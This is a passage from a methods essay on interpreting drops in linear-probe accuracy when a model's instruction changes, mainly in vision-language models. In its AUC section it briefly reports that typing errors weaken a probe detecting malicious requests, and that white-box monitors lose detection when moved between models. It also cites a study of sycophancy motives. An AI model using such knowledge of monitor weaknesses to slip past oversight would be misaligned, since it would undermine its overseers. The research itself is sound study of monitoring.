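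Rousselet points out that even a strict correction does not establish where a drop begins. Saying that it begins at layer 5 implies that there is no drop at layer 4, which a non-significant result at layer 4 does not show. A significant result at one layer and a non-significant result at the next also do not show that the two layers differ. The researcher can test that difference directly, or fit a change-point model to the whole curve. In Rousselet's simulations, a simple change-point method did better than the point-by-point methods. The researcher can also find the first layer with a drop in each bootstrap sample and report a range, such as layers 4 to 8.

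The first significant layer also depends on how many images the researcher tests. With 10,000 images, a drop of half a point can be significant, so a larger study of the same model will tend to find an earlier layer. Setting a minimum effect size removes most of this dependence. For example, the researcher might count a layer only if the whole interval for its drop lies above five points, provided that rewording alone usually produces a smaller drop. The researcher has to choose the minimum before anyone sees the results, because a curve over 32 layers usually crosses several plausible minimums at different layers, and it would be easy to pick the one that gives the most appealing story.

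The results need to include same-instruction accuracy next to the drop at every layer. In the early layers, little visual information may have reached the last token, so a probe there may be close to chance under any instruction.

### Yu and Lee's experiment

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) used transfer between prompts to work out what different layers of a vision-language model do. They trained probes to recognise dog breeds in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They wanted fine distinctions because boundaries between coarse classes would have been too robust to reveal small changes.

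Yu and Lee paired every training image with the same question, which they call the anchor: "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." The correct answer is yes for every dog, so neither the question nor the answer can help a probe tell breeds apart. They ran the model on every image and kept only those that got a confident yes. To have enough images left, they moved 300 per breed from ImageNet's training set to the validation set.

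For LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, they trained 32 probes on the activation at the last token. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. They included a test image only if the model gave the expected answer to both the anchor and the changed question. LLaVA-1.5 gave these results:

| Change to the question | Expected answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
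| Rewording: "picture" for "image", or "feature" for "show" | yes | Stable in layers 1–4, much lower in 5–13, then recovers |
| Another concept: "plane" for "animal" | no | Separates from the rewordings around layer 14 and stays low |
| Another answer format: 1 or 0 for yes or no | 1 | Like the rewordings before layer 12, rises in 12–15, then falls |

Yu and Lee infer four stages. Layers 1–4 encode the image regardless of the question (visual grounding). Layers 5–11 combine the image with the wording (lexical integration). In layers 12–15 the model reaches its decision (semantic reasoning), and from layer 16 it prepares the answer in the requested form.

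The pattern was similar in two other models. In LLaVA-Next, which uses about four times as many visual tokens, accuracy under the new answer format peaked in layers 10–15. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy under rewording was high in the first layer, dropped and stayed low through layer 10, then recovered in layers 21–28. Accuracy under the new format rose from layer 10 to layer 20.

Yu and Lee attribute the different layer ranges in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its language model. But Qwen2-VL also differs in its tokenizer, training data and handling of image resolution, so comparing three models cannot show that the architecture is the cause.

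The experiment fills only one row of the matrix, with the anchor as the source instruction and the changed questions as the test instructions. None of the questions asks about the breed, so, unlike in the colour-and-shape case, the probes track a property that the model never needs for its answer.

### A large drop without a new task

When Yu and Lee replaced "show" with "feature", probe accuracy fell by about 40% at layer 13, even though the meaning, the images and the correct answer stayed the same. This is the most useful result for anyone running a transfer test, because if they had tested only a change of task and found a drop that size, they might well have concluded that the new task changed the model's processing. The result is more striking because they compared only images on which the model answered correctly with both verbs.

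The rewordings are a well-matched baseline for the change of concept because each replaces a single word. Up to about layer 13, asking about a plane lowered accuracy in much the same way as changing the verb. The change of concept had a clear separate effect only in later layers.

The same result casts doubt on the boundary between two of the stages. Yu and Lee's example of sensitivity to wording is at layer 13, which their summary assigns to semantic reasoning, but elsewhere in the paper they say layers 5–13 combine image and wording. Layer 13 fits either description, because accuracy after the verb change is still low there while accuracy under the new format is rising in layers 12–15.

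Evidence from Salazar and colleagues suggests that a drop from rewording need not mean the model handles the image differently, even temporarily. They used causal patching to study how visual information reaches the last token in Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the model on one image, say a circle, and saved its activations at the positions of the question. They then ran it on a square and inserted the saved activations at those positions in every layer. If the model now answered "circle", it was relying on visual information stored in the question's tokens, whereas "square" meant it was relying on the image tokens.

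When the model had to name a shape, its answer followed the image tokens every time, under every wording tested. When it had to say where one shape was relative to another, its answer followed the question's tokens in 86.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the wording. In each task, then, the main route for visual information stayed the same when the wording changed. This experiment used a different model and a different measurement, and a probe's boundary may be much more sensitive to wording than the route is.

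The same study casts doubt on Yu and Lee's assumption, in their third test, that changing the answer format leaves the reasoning unchanged. Salazar and colleagues compared an open question about an object with the same question followed by a list of possible answers. The model named the synthetic shapes perfectly with both prompts, but with the list it relied much more on visual information in the question's tokens. Listing the options is a bigger change than replacing yes and no with 1 and 0, so this result doesn't refute Yu and Lee, but researchers should check the assumption.

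### Reading at the last token

LLaVA-1.5's template puts the image before the question, so the drops that Yu and Lee found in this model concern only the breed information that reaches the last token and the form it takes there.

This affects how to interpret the stability of layers 1–4, which Yu and Lee see as a stage in which the model encodes the image without regard to the wording. But they report only a subtle rise in accuracy over the first two layers, so these probes may have had little information about breed to lose when the wording changed.

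Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report consistent findings in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They blocked attention between chosen parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered this probability by about 60% on average when the block was centred on layers 0–4, with a second, smaller fall around layer 10. Preventing the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability most in the middle layers.

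The question's tokens therefore seem to take in visual information starting in the earliest layers, and the last token collects much of it later. A probe at the last token can miss this early mixing of image and text because it happens at other positions. The layer numbers are approximate, since each block covered nine layers. Zhang and colleagues used a larger model for their main results but found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with less early transfer from the parts of the image that the question didn't mention.

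Yu and Lee's last stage has better support. Zhang and colleagues tracked the probability of the answer word at the last token across the layers. A lower-case version became likely in the middle layers, then less likely as the probability of the capitalised version rose. That fits a late stage in which the model prepares the form of its answer.

It also suggests a simpler explanation for the late drops in probe accuracy. Accuracy recovered when the next word was still "yes" and fell, or stayed low, when it was "no" or "1". The activation at the last token may contain a strong component for the upcoming word, which disturbs a probe trained only on cases where that word was "yes". If so, the low accuracy after "plane" in the late layers is not evidence about reasoning.

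Adding the question "Does this image show a pet?" could help explain the drop in accuracy after "plane", because it changes the concept but keeps the answer as yes. If accuracy recovered in the late layers, the upcoming word would be the likely cause of the drop. If it stayed low, the concept would matter too. Studying the decision itself would also require images with and without animals, because the answer is always yes for Yu and Lee's training images, and a probe trained only on those can't learn to tell yes from no.

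### What the missing controls leave open

Yu and Lee report only the accuracy of the probes trained on the anchor question. Without a retrained probe, we don't know whether the breed was still readable at layer 13 after they changed the verb. Accuracy recovers in later layers, but the breed could still have been missing at layer 13, because each layer has its own probe and the last token can receive the information again from earlier positions by layer 20.

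They also don't report the AUC or the effect of centring (subtracting each instruction's mean activation before applying the probe). The drop after the change of verb could therefore come from a shift in the mean activation alone, without any change in how the breeds are arranged.

They also didn't train probes on a changed question and test them on the anchor. A similar drop in that direction would make it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of the anchor-trained probes. They give no intervals, so the boundaries between stages, such as the one between layers 4 and 5, have no measure of uncertainty. With only two rewordings, it's also hard to tell how typical a 40% drop is.

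Most of these gaps would take little computation to fill. Centring, the AUC and the intervals over images need only the test activations Yu and Lee already extracted. The retrained probe and the reverse test would require running the training images through the model once more with each changed question.

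## Shifted decision boundaries and changed norms

The drop that Yu and Lee found after changing one verb may only mean that the activations shifted together, leaving many on the wrong side of the old boundary. A change in the length of the activations can have the same effect. Either way, the breeds may be as well separated along the same direction as before. A researcher can check this without changing the probe's weights.

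### How the score moves

A two-colour probe computes *w* · *x* + *b* and answers "red" if the result is positive. The number *b* is the probe's bias. Suppose instruction B adds the same vector *m* to every activation. The score becomes

*w* · (*x* + *m*) + *b* = *w* · *x* + (*b* + *w* · *m*).

A mean shift therefore has the same effect as adding *w* · *m* to the bias. The images keep their order and spacing on the score scale, and only the zero point moves.

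Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that movement perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged, so only the part of *m* along *w* matters. If *w* has length 1 and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 20 in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.3. A shift that ruins accuracy is therefore probably not in a random direction. Either the instruction adds something related to colour, or the probe's weights include directions that change with the wording.

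Now suppose that B multiplies every activation by the same positive number *s*. The score becomes

*s*(*w* · *x*) + *b*.

If *b* is zero, the score keeps its sign and no prediction changes, however short the activations get. Otherwise, the boundary moves from *w* · *x* = −*b* to *w* · *x* = −*b*/*s*. Shrinking the activations gives the bias more weight, and as *s* approaches zero, the probe gives the same answer for every image.

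With several colours, the probe's choice between colours *j* and *k* depends on

(*w*_j − *w*_k) · *x* + (*b*_j − *b*_k).

A mean shift adds (*w*_j − *w*_k) · *m* to this, which differs from pair to pair, so the probe may start predicting "yellow" far too often. Scaling multiplies only the first term. It changes no predictions if all the biases are equal, but if they differ, the probe increasingly favours colours with a large bias as the activations shrink.

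Scaling the raw activations can also change the predictions of a probe trained on standardised activations, even if the probe's own bias *b* is zero. If *μ*_A and *σ*_A are the means and standard deviations of the training activations in each dimension, the score is *w* · ((*x* − *μ*_A)/*σ*_A) + *b*. This is the same as a probe on the raw activations with weights *w*/*σ*_A and bias *b* − *w* · (*μ*_A/*σ*_A), which is usually not zero. Standardising also doesn't remove a mean shift *m* if the means come from the source instruction, because the standardised activations under B then have a mean of *m*/*σ*_A instead of zero.

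### A worked example

Let *w* have length 1. Along *w*, red images average 5.5 and blue images 2.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in both classes. The probe's threshold is 4, so *b* = −4. Both averages are 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy is 93.3% if the colours are equally common. The AUC is 0.983.

Suppose the test instruction shifts every activation by −1.5 along *w*. The reds now average 4, which is the threshold, so the probe misclassifies half of them as blue. The blues average 1, and the probe classifies 99.9% of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 74.9%.

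Suppose instead that the instruction multiplies every activation by 0.727. The reds again average 4. The blues average 1.8, and because the noise also shrinks to 0.727, they lie three standard deviations below the threshold. Accuracy is again 74.9%.

The two results match because *x* − 1.5 and 0.727*x* (0.727 is 4/5.5, rounded) both exceed 4 exactly when *x* exceeds 5.5. Both changes have the same effect as raising the threshold from 4 to 5.5. For each image, the probe gives the same answer in both cases, so no analysis of its answers can distinguish them.

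The scores can distinguish the shift from the scaling. The shift lowers *w* · *x* by 1.5 for every image, while the scaling lowers it by 27%, which is 1.5 for a typical red image and 0.7 for a typical blue one. Because the images are the same under both instructions, the researcher can plot each image's change in *w* · *x* against its original value. A shift gives a flat line, and scaling gives a sloping line through the origin.

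The errors also go mostly one way, with the probe labeling half the reds "blue" and almost no blues "red". Counting how often the probe gives each answer is an easy early check for a misplaced threshold.

The table shows accuracy in this example after each control described below. The norm-matching row assumes the whole activation has a norm of 20.

| Control | After the shift | After the scaling |
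|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Refitting the bias | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Centring | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Norm matching | about 76% | 93.3% |

### AUC

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the red and blue images against each other. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change that ranking, so the AUC stays at 0.983 after the shift and after the scaling. The AUC requires no new fitting, so it is sensible to compute it as soon as accuracy falls.

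The researcher has to compute the AUC separately under each instruction. Pooling the scores from A and B also compares reds under one instruction with blues under the other, so the shift affects the result. In the example, this would lower the AUC to 0.955.

With six colours, the safest method is to take each pair of colours and rank their images by the difference between the two colour scores. The probabilities that most software reports are less suitable because each one depends on all six scores. A mean shift changes those scores by different amounts, so the ranking can change even though the class directions still work.

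A probe's AUC can also stay almost the same while the probe gets much worse at low false-alarm rates. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to recognise malicious requests from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, and then added about three typing errors to each message. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious requests, down from 97.4%. The errors had moved the malicious and benign messages by different amounts, so resetting the threshold could not restore the original performance.

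Part of the reason is that AUC is compressed near its maximum. The small fall from 0.998 to 0.9925 means that the share of pairs in the wrong order nearly quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.75%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar pattern for probes moved from one language model to another, where the detection rate at 10% false alarms showed larger losses than the AUC did.

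For this reason, it helps to report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate alongside the AUC. If the instruction only shifts or scales the activations, the AUC stays the same, and so does the detection rate once the researcher resets the threshold. If the detection rate falls sharply while the AUC barely moves, the instruction has done more than shift or scale the activations.

### Refitting only the bias

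Another control is to keep *w* fixed, refit *b* on labelled images under the test instruction, and measure accuracy on different images under that instruction. In the worked example, the best threshold is 2.5 after the shift and 2.9 after the scaling, and accuracy returns to 93.3% both times. With six colours, the researcher refits all six biases. This can undo a shift exactly, by replacing each *b*_k with *b*_k − *w*_k · *m*, or a scaling, by replacing it with *s* times *b*_k.

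The result is an accuracy, unlike the AUC, so it can be compared directly with same-instruction accuracy and with the accuracy of a retrained probe. Obtaining it also takes few labels, because there is little to fit. Placing the threshold midway between the two class averages, each estimated from 25 images, would typically miss the best position by 0.14, which would lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

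Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, show how far the best threshold can move when only the wording changes. They took medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles. They trained a probe on the textbook versions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, then tested it on 100 held-out facts in every style. The probe outputs a probability that the answer is correct, and its default cutoff is 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

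| Style | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best cutoff | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient's question | 0.730 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

The best cutoff ranges over almost the whole scale, and it varied similarly for the other three models. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but preserves their ranking. The table supports the claim about scale better than the one about ranking. Even with the best cutoffs, accuracy on the three rewritten styles is only 65% to 68%, against 76.5% on textbook wording, and the AUC is lower by 0.08 to 0.13. A misplaced cutoff therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

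The true share is probably smaller still. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same test items they used to measure accuracy, and they warn that this gives an optimistic upper bound. With only 200 items per style, the best cutoff is also noisy. A researcher who picks the cutoff on the test images will nearly always recover some accuracy, even when a shifted cutoff didn't cause the drop.

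The threshold was plainly wrong in one of their conditions. When they tested the probe for Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes, half of the 200 answers were correct, but the reported scores imply that the probe accepted only 15 of them. Accuracy was 53.5%, close to guessing. The best threshold raised it only to 61.5%, because the AUC was 0.613.

Mishra and colleagues also tested corrections to the probabilities, fitting them on one half of the held-out items and scoring them on the other. A simple logistic correction cut the average calibration error (the gap between the probabilities and how often the answers are correct) from 0.341 to 0.135. A more flexible correction reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. The risk of overfitting is also a good reason to refit only the probe's bias.

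Their experiment uses text, so we can't infer from it how large these effects are for visual properties. Tsatsos also found that a threshold set on one collection of harmful requests failed on another, so the problem isn't limited to changes of style.

### Centring

Centring removes the mean shift directly and needs no labels under the test instruction. The researcher computes the mean activation under each instruction, *μ*_A and *μ*_B, and applies the old probe to

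*x* − *μ*_B + *μ*_A.

If B adds the same vector *m* to every activation, then *μ*_B − *μ*_A equals *m* and the correction is exact.

In the worked example, centring also repairs the scaling, but only because the threshold of 4 is exactly the average of all the images. In general, the centred score after scaling is

*s* *w* · (*x* − *μ*_A) + (*w* · *μ*_A + *b*).

The last bracket is the score of the average activation under A. If this score is zero, *s* no longer affects any prediction. If it isn't, for example because the training images contained more reds than blues, scaling still moves the boundary somewhat.

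Centring is safest when both means come from the same images and the classes are equally common. With the same images, a pure shift cancels exactly, whatever the mix of colours. With different images, the means can differ because the images' content differs. Suppose the instruction has no effect, but 50% of the images used to compute *μ*_A are red and 80% of those used to compute *μ*_B are. The average along *w* is then 4 in the first set and 4.9 in the second. Centring subtracts this difference of 0.9 as if the instruction had caused it, which lowers accuracy on the second set from 93.3% to 77.9%.

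The simplest way to avoid this is to run the training images under both instructions and compute both means from the resulting activations. The researcher needs those activations anyway to retrain the probe, and the correction then doesn't use the test images.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a large mean shift in a real model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and distinguished three motives for it: warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. They ran Gemma-2-9B on 948 social situations, each with several system prompts that described a personality with one of these motives. They then trained a probe to identify the motive from the activations at the last token, and tested it on 20 new scenarios for each motive. These scenarios had no personality prompt, and the situation itself supplied the motive.

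At layer 22, the unchanged probe scored 45.0%, compared with the one third expected from guessing. After Jain and colleagues standardised each set of activations with its own means and standard deviations, the same probe scored 81.7%. A retrained probe scored 100%, so standardising closed about two thirds of the gap between the transferred and retrained probes.

Jain and colleagues attribute the failure of the uncorrected probe to a constant offset that the personality prompt adds to all activations, whichever motive it describes. That is plausible, but they didn't test centring alone. Their correction also divides by each set's own standard deviations, which rescales every dimension separately and may account for some of the recovery. The scenarios changed along with the prompt, so the offset may also reflect their content. With only 60 test scenarios, the standard error of the 81.7% is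 about five percentage points.

The same correction recovered much less accuracy in other settings. At layer 18 it raised accuracy from 35.0% to 58.3%, while a retrained probe reached 96.7%. When Jain and colleagues added a fourth, neutral category at layer 22, the correction raised accuracy from 26.3% to 50.0%. A common offset can't fully explain those drops. Jain and colleagues note that their correction leaves any rotation in place.

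### Norm matching

Norm matching rescales the activations under B so that their average length equals the average length under A. If the instruction only scaled the activations, this recovers the activations under A exactly.

Rescaling activations to equal norms does very little to correct a mean shift. In the worked example, suppose the whole activation has a norm of 20, with only a few units from the class direction. Scaling by 0.727 shortens it to 14.5, which is easy to detect and reverse. The shift of −1.5 shortens it to about 19.8, a change of 1%. Rescaling by 1% moves the reds from 4.00 to 4.05 and leaves accuracy near 76%. Equal norms under two instructions therefore don't rule out a shift large enough to ruin the probe.

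Activations in real models are similarly lopsided. When Jain and colleagues changed only the personality prompt, the cosine between the old and new activations for the same situation was about 0.99, an angle of 8 degrees, but a probe could identify the motive perfectly from that small difference. By contrast, David and colleagues found that a typing error turned the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average while its norm stayed about the same, so norm matching would have had nothing to correct.

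Norm matching can also make a probe less accurate. The activations of language models often contain a few coordinates with very large values, and Tsatsos found that these dominated comparisons between raw vectors. Suppose the norm is 20 and one such coordinate has a value of 18 (the squares of the lengths add, so the remaining coordinates together have a length of 8.7). If the instruction halves that coordinate and changes nothing else, the norm falls to 12.5. Norm matching then multiplies every coordinate by 1.6. This moves the blues from 2.5 to 4.0, which is on the threshold, and the probe's accuracy falls from 93.3% before matching to about 75%. Before matching norms, the researcher should check whether the change in length comes from a few coordinates.

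Rescaling every activation to the same length, instead of multiplying them all by one factor, removes differences in length between images, some of which may carry information about the property. The source probe would also have to be trained on activations rescaled in the same way.

A more radical option is to discard length. Bakker and Louizos replace each activation with a list of its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, typically 300, and train the probe on those angles. Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change its angles, so scaling can't affect the result. They designed the method for moving probes between models, and each model processes the reference examples itself. Using it the same way between instructions would hide some changes that this test should detect. If B rotated all the activations together, the reference examples would rotate too, every angle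 would stay the same, and the transfer drop would disappear.

### How norms vary inside a model

Activation norms depend heavily on the layer and the position. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Unseen Bias* that norms tend to grow from layer to layer in most current language models. Each layer computes its update from a copy of the activation normalised to a standard length, then adds that update to the original activation, which is not normalised.

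The visual tokens are already long when they enter the language model. Li and colleagues measured their average norm in four models, alongside that of the vectors that stand for words:

| Model | Visual tokens (standard deviation) | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 (45.6) | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 (25.7) | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.8 (2.2) | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 (2.0) | 0.80 |

According to *HiViS* (2025), a paper on making vision-language models answer faster, visual tokens have larger magnitudes than text tokens in the early layers, but the two are roughly balanced by the last layers.

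Researchers should therefore never apply a probe to a different layer or kind of position without correcting for length. Norms also vary widely among visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 their standard deviation is larger than their mean, so a few very long tokens can dominate the average. If researchers read different patches under the two instructions, the norms may differ for that reason alone.

Tsatsos notes that a widely used software library returns the final-layer activations of Qwen2 and Llama models after a normalisation step, but returns those of earlier layers without it. A drop caused by changed norms could therefore disappear at the last layer, and a researcher might mistake this for a real recovery.

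In the design that Li and colleagues describe, each layer normalises its input, so multiplying an activation by 0.727 barely changes the update computed at that position, provided the other positions stay the same. A probe with a non-zero bias, applied to raw activations, can lose 18 points from the same change. Norm still has some effect on the model, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. But a drop that norm matching repairs may reflect how the probe reads activations more than any change that affects the next layer.

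None of these measurements shows how much norms change when an instruction asks for shape instead of colour. The researcher has to measure that in the model being studied, by comparing the norm of each image's activation at the same layer and position under the two instructions.

Brain imaging has a related problem that needs a different remedy. In *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research*, Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard (2014) cite work by Smith and colleagues showing that decoding accuracy rises with the average strength of the brain's response, even when the response is no more specific to what the person sees. Sandberg and colleagues recommend comparing responses of equal strength where possible. Some of the noise in a scan comes from the measurement and doesn't shrink with the response, so a weaker response is harder to decode even with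 a newly trained classifier. In a language model, by contrast, uniform scaling shrinks the differences between classes and the variation within them by the same factor, so a retrained probe can do as well as before. Its accuracy is therefore a useful check on whether scaling is the only change.

### What a recovery means

If centring or fitting a new bias brings transfer accuracy back to the same-instruction level, the instruction moved the activations, but the old class direction still separates the colours. Accuracy dropped because the activations shifted or changed in scale relative to a fixed threshold. It would be wrong to report either that the instruction had no effect on the representation or that the model now represents colour differently.

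The class direction may also have changed despite recovery. The old weights only have to point close enough to the new direction to score most reds above most blues, and when the classes lie far apart, the two directions can differ a lot.

Refitting the biases often recovers only part of the lost accuracy, as it did for Jain and colleagues. Reporting the sizes of the recovered and unrecovered parts is then more informative than deciding whether the probe "transferred". Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and refitting the biases brings it back to 88%. Misplaced thresholds caused 18 points of the 25-point drop. The other seven points must have another cause, such as a rotated class direction or a weaker signal, and only those seven could support a claim that the instruction changed how the model separates colours.

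## When the probe has learned the wording or the answer

A drop that remains after the researcher refits the biases can still come from the probe. Its weights may suit only activations produced under the source instruction, or, at the last token, the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give. In either case, the drop is poor evidence about how the model represents colour.

### Two kinds of overfitting

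Overfitting usually means fitting sample noise. With a few hundred images and thousands of dimensions, some dimensions differ between red and blue images by chance, and the probe gives them weight. Those differences don't recur in new images, so accuracy is lower on held-out images even under the source instruction. A probe that scores 100% on its training images and 80% on held-out ones has fitted a lot of noise. But the transfer drop is measured from the 80%, so fitting noise doesn't by itself cause a transfer drop.

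A probe can also rely on patterns that run through all the source data because every example uses the same prompt. Held-out images under the same instruction share these patterns, so accuracy on them stays high and the problem appears only when the instruction changes.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on a text model, Llama-3.1-8B, to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out sentences of this form. On sentences containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Neither the training sentences nor the held-out ones contained "not", so testing on the held-out sentences could not reveal the problem.

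In a colour-and-shape experiment with a fixed instruction, the wording can't reveal the colour, but the probe can still learn weights that work only with that wording.

### How a weak penalty creates a drop

If a probe separates red from blue using dimensions with independent Gaussian noise, the best weight for each dimension is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. A dimension that barely varies within a class can therefore get a very large weight.

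Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| | Difference between red and blue | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

Held-out accuracy under the source instruction is 94.3% with both dimensions and would be 93.3% with dimension 1 alone, so dimension 2 adds only one percentage point.

Now suppose a new instruction moves every activation by −0.05 along dimension 2. This shift is small compared with the gap of 3 in dimension 1, but the probe's weight of 100 on dimension 2 turns it into a change of −5 in the score. The average red image now scores at the threshold, and accuracy falls to 75%.

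Centring would correct this mean shift, but it wouldn't help if the new instruction instead made dimension 2 more variable. If the standard deviation of dimension 2 rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the old probe's accuracy falls to 68%, even with centring. A retrained probe reaches 93.3% by largely ignoring dimension 2. Dimension 1, which carries nearly all the information about colour, is the same throughout.

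Fitting noise can cause a similar drop in accuracy when the prompt changes. With 200 images per colour, dimension 2 would typically differ between the colours by about 0.001 by chance, even if it were unrelated to colour, and the probe would give it a weight of about 10. That weight would barely affect accuracy on held-out images under the source instruction. But if a new instruction shifted the representations by −0.45 along that dimension, accuracy would fall from 93% to 75%.

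A penalty on large weights limits the problem. In this example, it works like adding a constant to each variance before dividing. If the constant is 0.01, the weights become 2.97 and 0.99. The probe loses one point of accuracy under the source instruction, and the shift of −0.05 now changes the score by only 0.05.

Standardising the activations first removes this protection. It gives both dimensions a standard deviation of 1, so the shift of −0.05 becomes −5. The penalty then shrinks both weights by the same factor, and accuracy under the new instruction is again 75%, however strong the penalty is. The test is therefore worth repeating on activations that have not been standardised.

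This arithmetic shows that a drop can arise in this way, but not how often it does in real models.

### Changing the prompt style in text models

Bakker and Louizos report a result that fits this account, although they studied text models and did not test the mechanism. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions, drawn from three collections with either two or four options per question. For each of six models, they trained a probe on the last token to predict which option was correct.

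Bakker and Louizos compared three kinds of probe. Standard probes used the activations from one layer. Anchored probes used angles to reference examples instead. Transferred probes were anchored probes trained on a different model. They chose these by testing how well each candidate worked on the other available models, without using labels from the target model.

They trained and selected all the probes under a default prompt, then applied them unchanged under a minimal one. The minimal prompt kept the question, the options and the cue "Answer:", but dropped the system instruction to reply with only a letter. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points out of 100, and in the detection rate at 10% false alarms, which they measured on the two-option sets.

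| Probe | Change in AUC | Change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −11.1 | −23.7 |
| Anchored, same model | −8.1 | about −14 |
| Anchored, transferred from another model | about 1 | about 1 |

Under the default prompt, the transferred probes scored 4.1 points lower than the anchored probes trained on the same model. Under the minimal prompt, they scored about three points higher, even if we assume that the whole change in their score was a drop.

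Bakker and Louizos suggest that the strongest same-model probes use predictive but brittle features that depend on both the model and the prompt style. A probe that works on another model can't depend on features peculiar to the first, so it should lose less accuracy when the prompt changes. They call this interpretation tentative because they tested only one family of prompt changes.

The transferred probes stayed stable, so it's also unlikely that the correct option became unreadable under the minimal prompt. A misplaced threshold can't explain the fall in AUC on the two-option sets either. But dropping the system instruction changed what the model had been told to do as well as the style of the prompt, and Bakker and Louizos don't report results for probes retrained under the minimal prompt.

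Other probes were trained to predict which option the model itself would choose. Most of their scores changed by only a few points under the minimal prompt, probably because every version of the prompt asked for the same answer, and a probe that reads the upcoming answer can still work when the wording changes.

### The answer confound

The same kind of probe will fail when the question changes. Under the colour instruction, the last token of a prompt about a red square may carry a strong signal for the word "red", and a colour probe trained on that token can succeed by reading this signal. Under the shape instruction, the last token carries a signal for "square" instead, so the probe's accuracy falls even if the model's visual representation of red has not changed.

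Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured a similar effect in 16 text models. They trained probes to read the last letter of a word from the word's own tokens or from the last token of the prompt. They compared the probes' accuracy with a floor, the best score a classifier could get from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

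| Where the probe reads | Does the prompt ask for the last letter? | Average accuracy above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Yes | 39 points |
| Last token of the prompt | No | None |
| The word's own tokens | No | 30 points |

When the question was removed, probe accuracy at the last token fell from about 95% to about 55%. The information was still available at the word's own tokens, so probing only the last token would have understated it.

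Acharya and colleagues then tested how much the effect of asking about the word's letters depended on which property the prompt asked for. For the last letter, about 70% of the effect depended on asking for that letter, and a question about another property produced only 8%. For the most frequent letter, the shares were 40% and 38%. They retrained the probe for every prompt, so these figures describe how readable the property was at the last token, not how well a probe trained on one prompt would transfer to another.

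Asking had a larger effect in bigger models, and the increase came from the second half of the layers. A transfer drop in the late layers of a large model is therefore especially likely to involve the answer.

A high score at the last token is also weak evidence that a probe has found a visual representation. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) probed models that answer questions about documents. Across many tasks and models, probes for the correct answer did best at the last token. Most probes at the image tokens scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

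The last token can also reveal how certain the model is. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes on the last prompt token of four text models to predict how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few answers. Given two new questions, the probes identified the one with the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time. If a vision-language model is surer about red than about orange, a probe could use that difference to tell the colours apart under a colour instruction, but not under a shape instruction, where the model's certainty depends on the shape.

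### Properties relevant to both instructions, to one or to neither

Comparing several properties helps to show whether the probe has learned the answer. The table lists the main influences on transfer accuracy at the last token when the source instruction asks for an object's colour.

| Property | Test instruction | Relevant to | Likely influences on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Name the shape | Neither | New wording and a different kind of answer |
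| Colour | Name the shape | Source only | The same, plus the loss of the colour answer and any change in how the model handles colour |
| Shape | Name the shape | Test only | New wording, perhaps offset by an answer that now gives the shape |
| Colour | Say whether the colour is warm or cool | Both | New wording and a less specific answer about colour |

If the size probe loses as much accuracy as the colour probe, the drop probably has little to do with colour. If only the colour probe loses accuracy, and only when colour stops being relevant, the drop depends on what the question asks, though the cause could still be the answer the model is preparing.

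This comparison works only if the properties are about equally hard for a probe to read. A size probe with 99% accuracy and a wide margin may show no drop under a change that would lower a weaker probe's accuracy by 10 points.

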